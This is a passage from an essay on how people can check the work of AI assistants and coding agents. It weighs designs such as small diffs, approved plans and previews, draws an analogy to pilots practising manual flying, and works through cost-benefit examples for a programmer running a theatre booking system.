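Another weakness of optional checks is that people may not use them when an answer is wrong. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that cues to verify did not make people more likely to do so, and may even have made them less critical. Highly credible sources reduced checking. People checked mainly when they already doubted the content, so an optional button does little to catch plausible mistakes. A required check avoids this problem but takes time on every answer. At one minute each, 50 answers a day would take 50 minutes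 to check, so it makes sense to require checks only for the few answers where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Proposals for coding agents

Programmers have suggested many ways to make an agent's work easier to check, but the evidence for them is limited. Wang and colleagues argue for several of them in a position paper. They propose designs and ways to measure them, but do not test the designs on users.

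Keeping changes small is the most obviously appealing design. Wang and colleagues compared agents' solutions on SWE-bench with the reference solutions and found that the agents' were consistently longer, so a reviewer reads extra lines that the task did not need. Wu and colleagues' survey also supports keeping changes small. Asking the agent for a shorter solution is better than splitting a long one, because splitting a 400-line change into ten pieces doesn't reduce the total reading and can hide a fault in how the pieces fit together.

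An agent can also present a plan for approval before it edits anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that it also stop at "control points", where the work could go in different directions. For example, a request for a booking page might not mention whether customers need an account. The shop's owner can answer that in five seconds before the agent starts, while changing it afterwards may mean rewriting half the page. But the agent has to recognise which choices matter. A plan also shows only what the agent intends to do, and developers may assume the agent followed it, as some of those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did.

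Readable code mainly helps people who can read code. Wang and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers preferred to inspect the details, while beginners relied on plain-language explanations and what they could see the program do. Even for experts, making agents' code tidier would add little, because it is already neat. Clear names and a short note on why each rule exists would probably help more.

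For people who don't read code, the agent can show results in a form they can judge, such as a preview of the page or a summary they can explore. The best evidence for this comes from the healthcare platform, whose operator could judge pages but not backups. When users can't see a result for themselves, the agent has to show it to them, for example by restoring the backup and displaying its patient record count beside the live database's.

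Indirect evidence of this kind gives reasons to expect the designs to help, but it can't show by how much. A trial could use Wang and colleagues' definition of verifiability, which is how often a person's verdict on the agent's work agrees with the truth. Researchers could take 40 changes, plant errors in half of them, and randomly assign programmers to see them as one long diff, as short diffs, or with a preview. They could count correct verdicts to measure checking, record the minutes taken to measure speed, and give a debugging test without the agent a week later to measure skill. The trial needs correct changes as well as faulty ones, because a display that made programmers reject everything would also catch every error.

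### Scheduled practice in aviation

Airlines can't slow the autopilot down to teach pilots, so pilots practise flying by hand separately. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov proposes that they do this regularly in the simulator and, when conditions are safe, on ordinary flights. The programme includes training in preventing and recovering from loss of control, which Leonidov links in several accidents to insufficient hand-flying experience.

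The FAA has also encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate, in a 2013 safety alert. It addressed manual flying again in a 2017 alert, and in 2022 it issued an advisory circular on managing the flight path.

Leonidov's programme is a proposal, so evidence that practice works must come from other studies. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately by hand, but they did not assign pilots to practise, so the difference may have other causes. Koglbauer (2016), whom Leonidov cites, reports that simulator training improved pilots' memory for procedures and that they could apply what they had learned more widely in critical situations. Those skills are closer to what a pilot needs for checking than accurate hand flying is.

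Hand flying was the skill that held up best among Casner's 747 pilots, so an airline that schedules only hand-flown approaches may be having its pilots practise the wrong skill. A better session might take away the flight computer's map or introduce a fault that pilots have not rehearsed.

Unlike the other designs, scheduled practice doesn't slow the assistant down. The employer pays for it, and the cost is visible. User acceptance is also less of a problem, because a pilot can't dismiss a simulator session the way a user dismisses a pop-up.

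### One programmer and three tasks

Consider a programmer who maintains the booking system of a small theatre with a coding agent. On Monday, the agent adds a field for phone numbers to a form, which the programmer has done by hand many times. On Tuesday, it adds card payments using a library that the programmer has never seen. On Wednesday, a show is cancelled, and the agent has to refund everyone who booked. The rule from earlier, that a check pays when its expected benefit is larger than its cost, gives a different answer each day. (All the numbers are invented.)

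| Task and check | Chance of a serious error | Share the check catches | Loss avoided | Value of the check | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone field: try the form in a preview | 1% | 80% | 120 min | 1 min | 0.5 min |
| Phone field: approve a written plan first | 1% | 40% | 120 min | 0.5 min | 3 min |
| Payments: read short changes one at a time | 10% | 50% | 600 min | 30 min | 25 min |
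| Refunds: compare the list with the box office's records | 3% | 90% | 6,000 min | 162 min | 20 min |

A preview is enough for the phone field. The programmer knows what the form should do and will see at once if it doesn't, and a checkpoint can restore the old version. A written plan takes more time than it saves, and feedback about relying on the agent would be a nuisance, because the programmer already has the skill. A programmer who wants to keep that skill can add the occasional field by hand, which at 18 extra minutes once a month takes less than four hours a year. However, like hand-flying an approach in good weather, this preserves the skill that was least at risk.

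Payment work is where the learning designs could save more time than they take. The check in the table saves barely more time than it takes, partly because someone who doesn't know the library misses half of the errors. Suppose the programmer spends another 15 minutes asking the agent how the library handles a payment that fails halfway, and this raises the share of errors caught in later payment work from 50% to 70%. That saves an average of 10% × 20% × 600 = 12 minutes on each later change, so two changes save more than the 15 minutes spent. If the programmer will never work on payments again, it would be better to have a colleague who knows the library review the code.

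The experiments give some support for asking such questions, for example among Shen and Tamkin's participants who asked only about concepts. But no trial in this group has tested whether asking them raises the share of errors caught at all, let alone by 20 points. Designers could easily try having the agent explain its approach by default before writing the code, or point out that it has now written the same payment logic four times. A plan is worth reading here too, mainly for the parts the programmer can judge, such as whether the theatre charges the card at booking or on the night.

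The refunds need the most careful checking, and it has to happen before the agent acts, because restoring a checkpoint can't bring the money back. The programmer should first ask the box office how many bookings the show had and how much they came to, so that the agent's figure can't influence the count. Say the box office has 400 bookings and the agent's list has 412, because twelve people had already moved to another date. The programmer wouldn't have known this, and a tidy diff wouldn't have shown it. Once the list is right and has been approved, the payment program should run exactly that list, without the agent working it out again. The programmer can also have the program pay five refunds and check that the amounts have reached the right customers before releasing the other 395.
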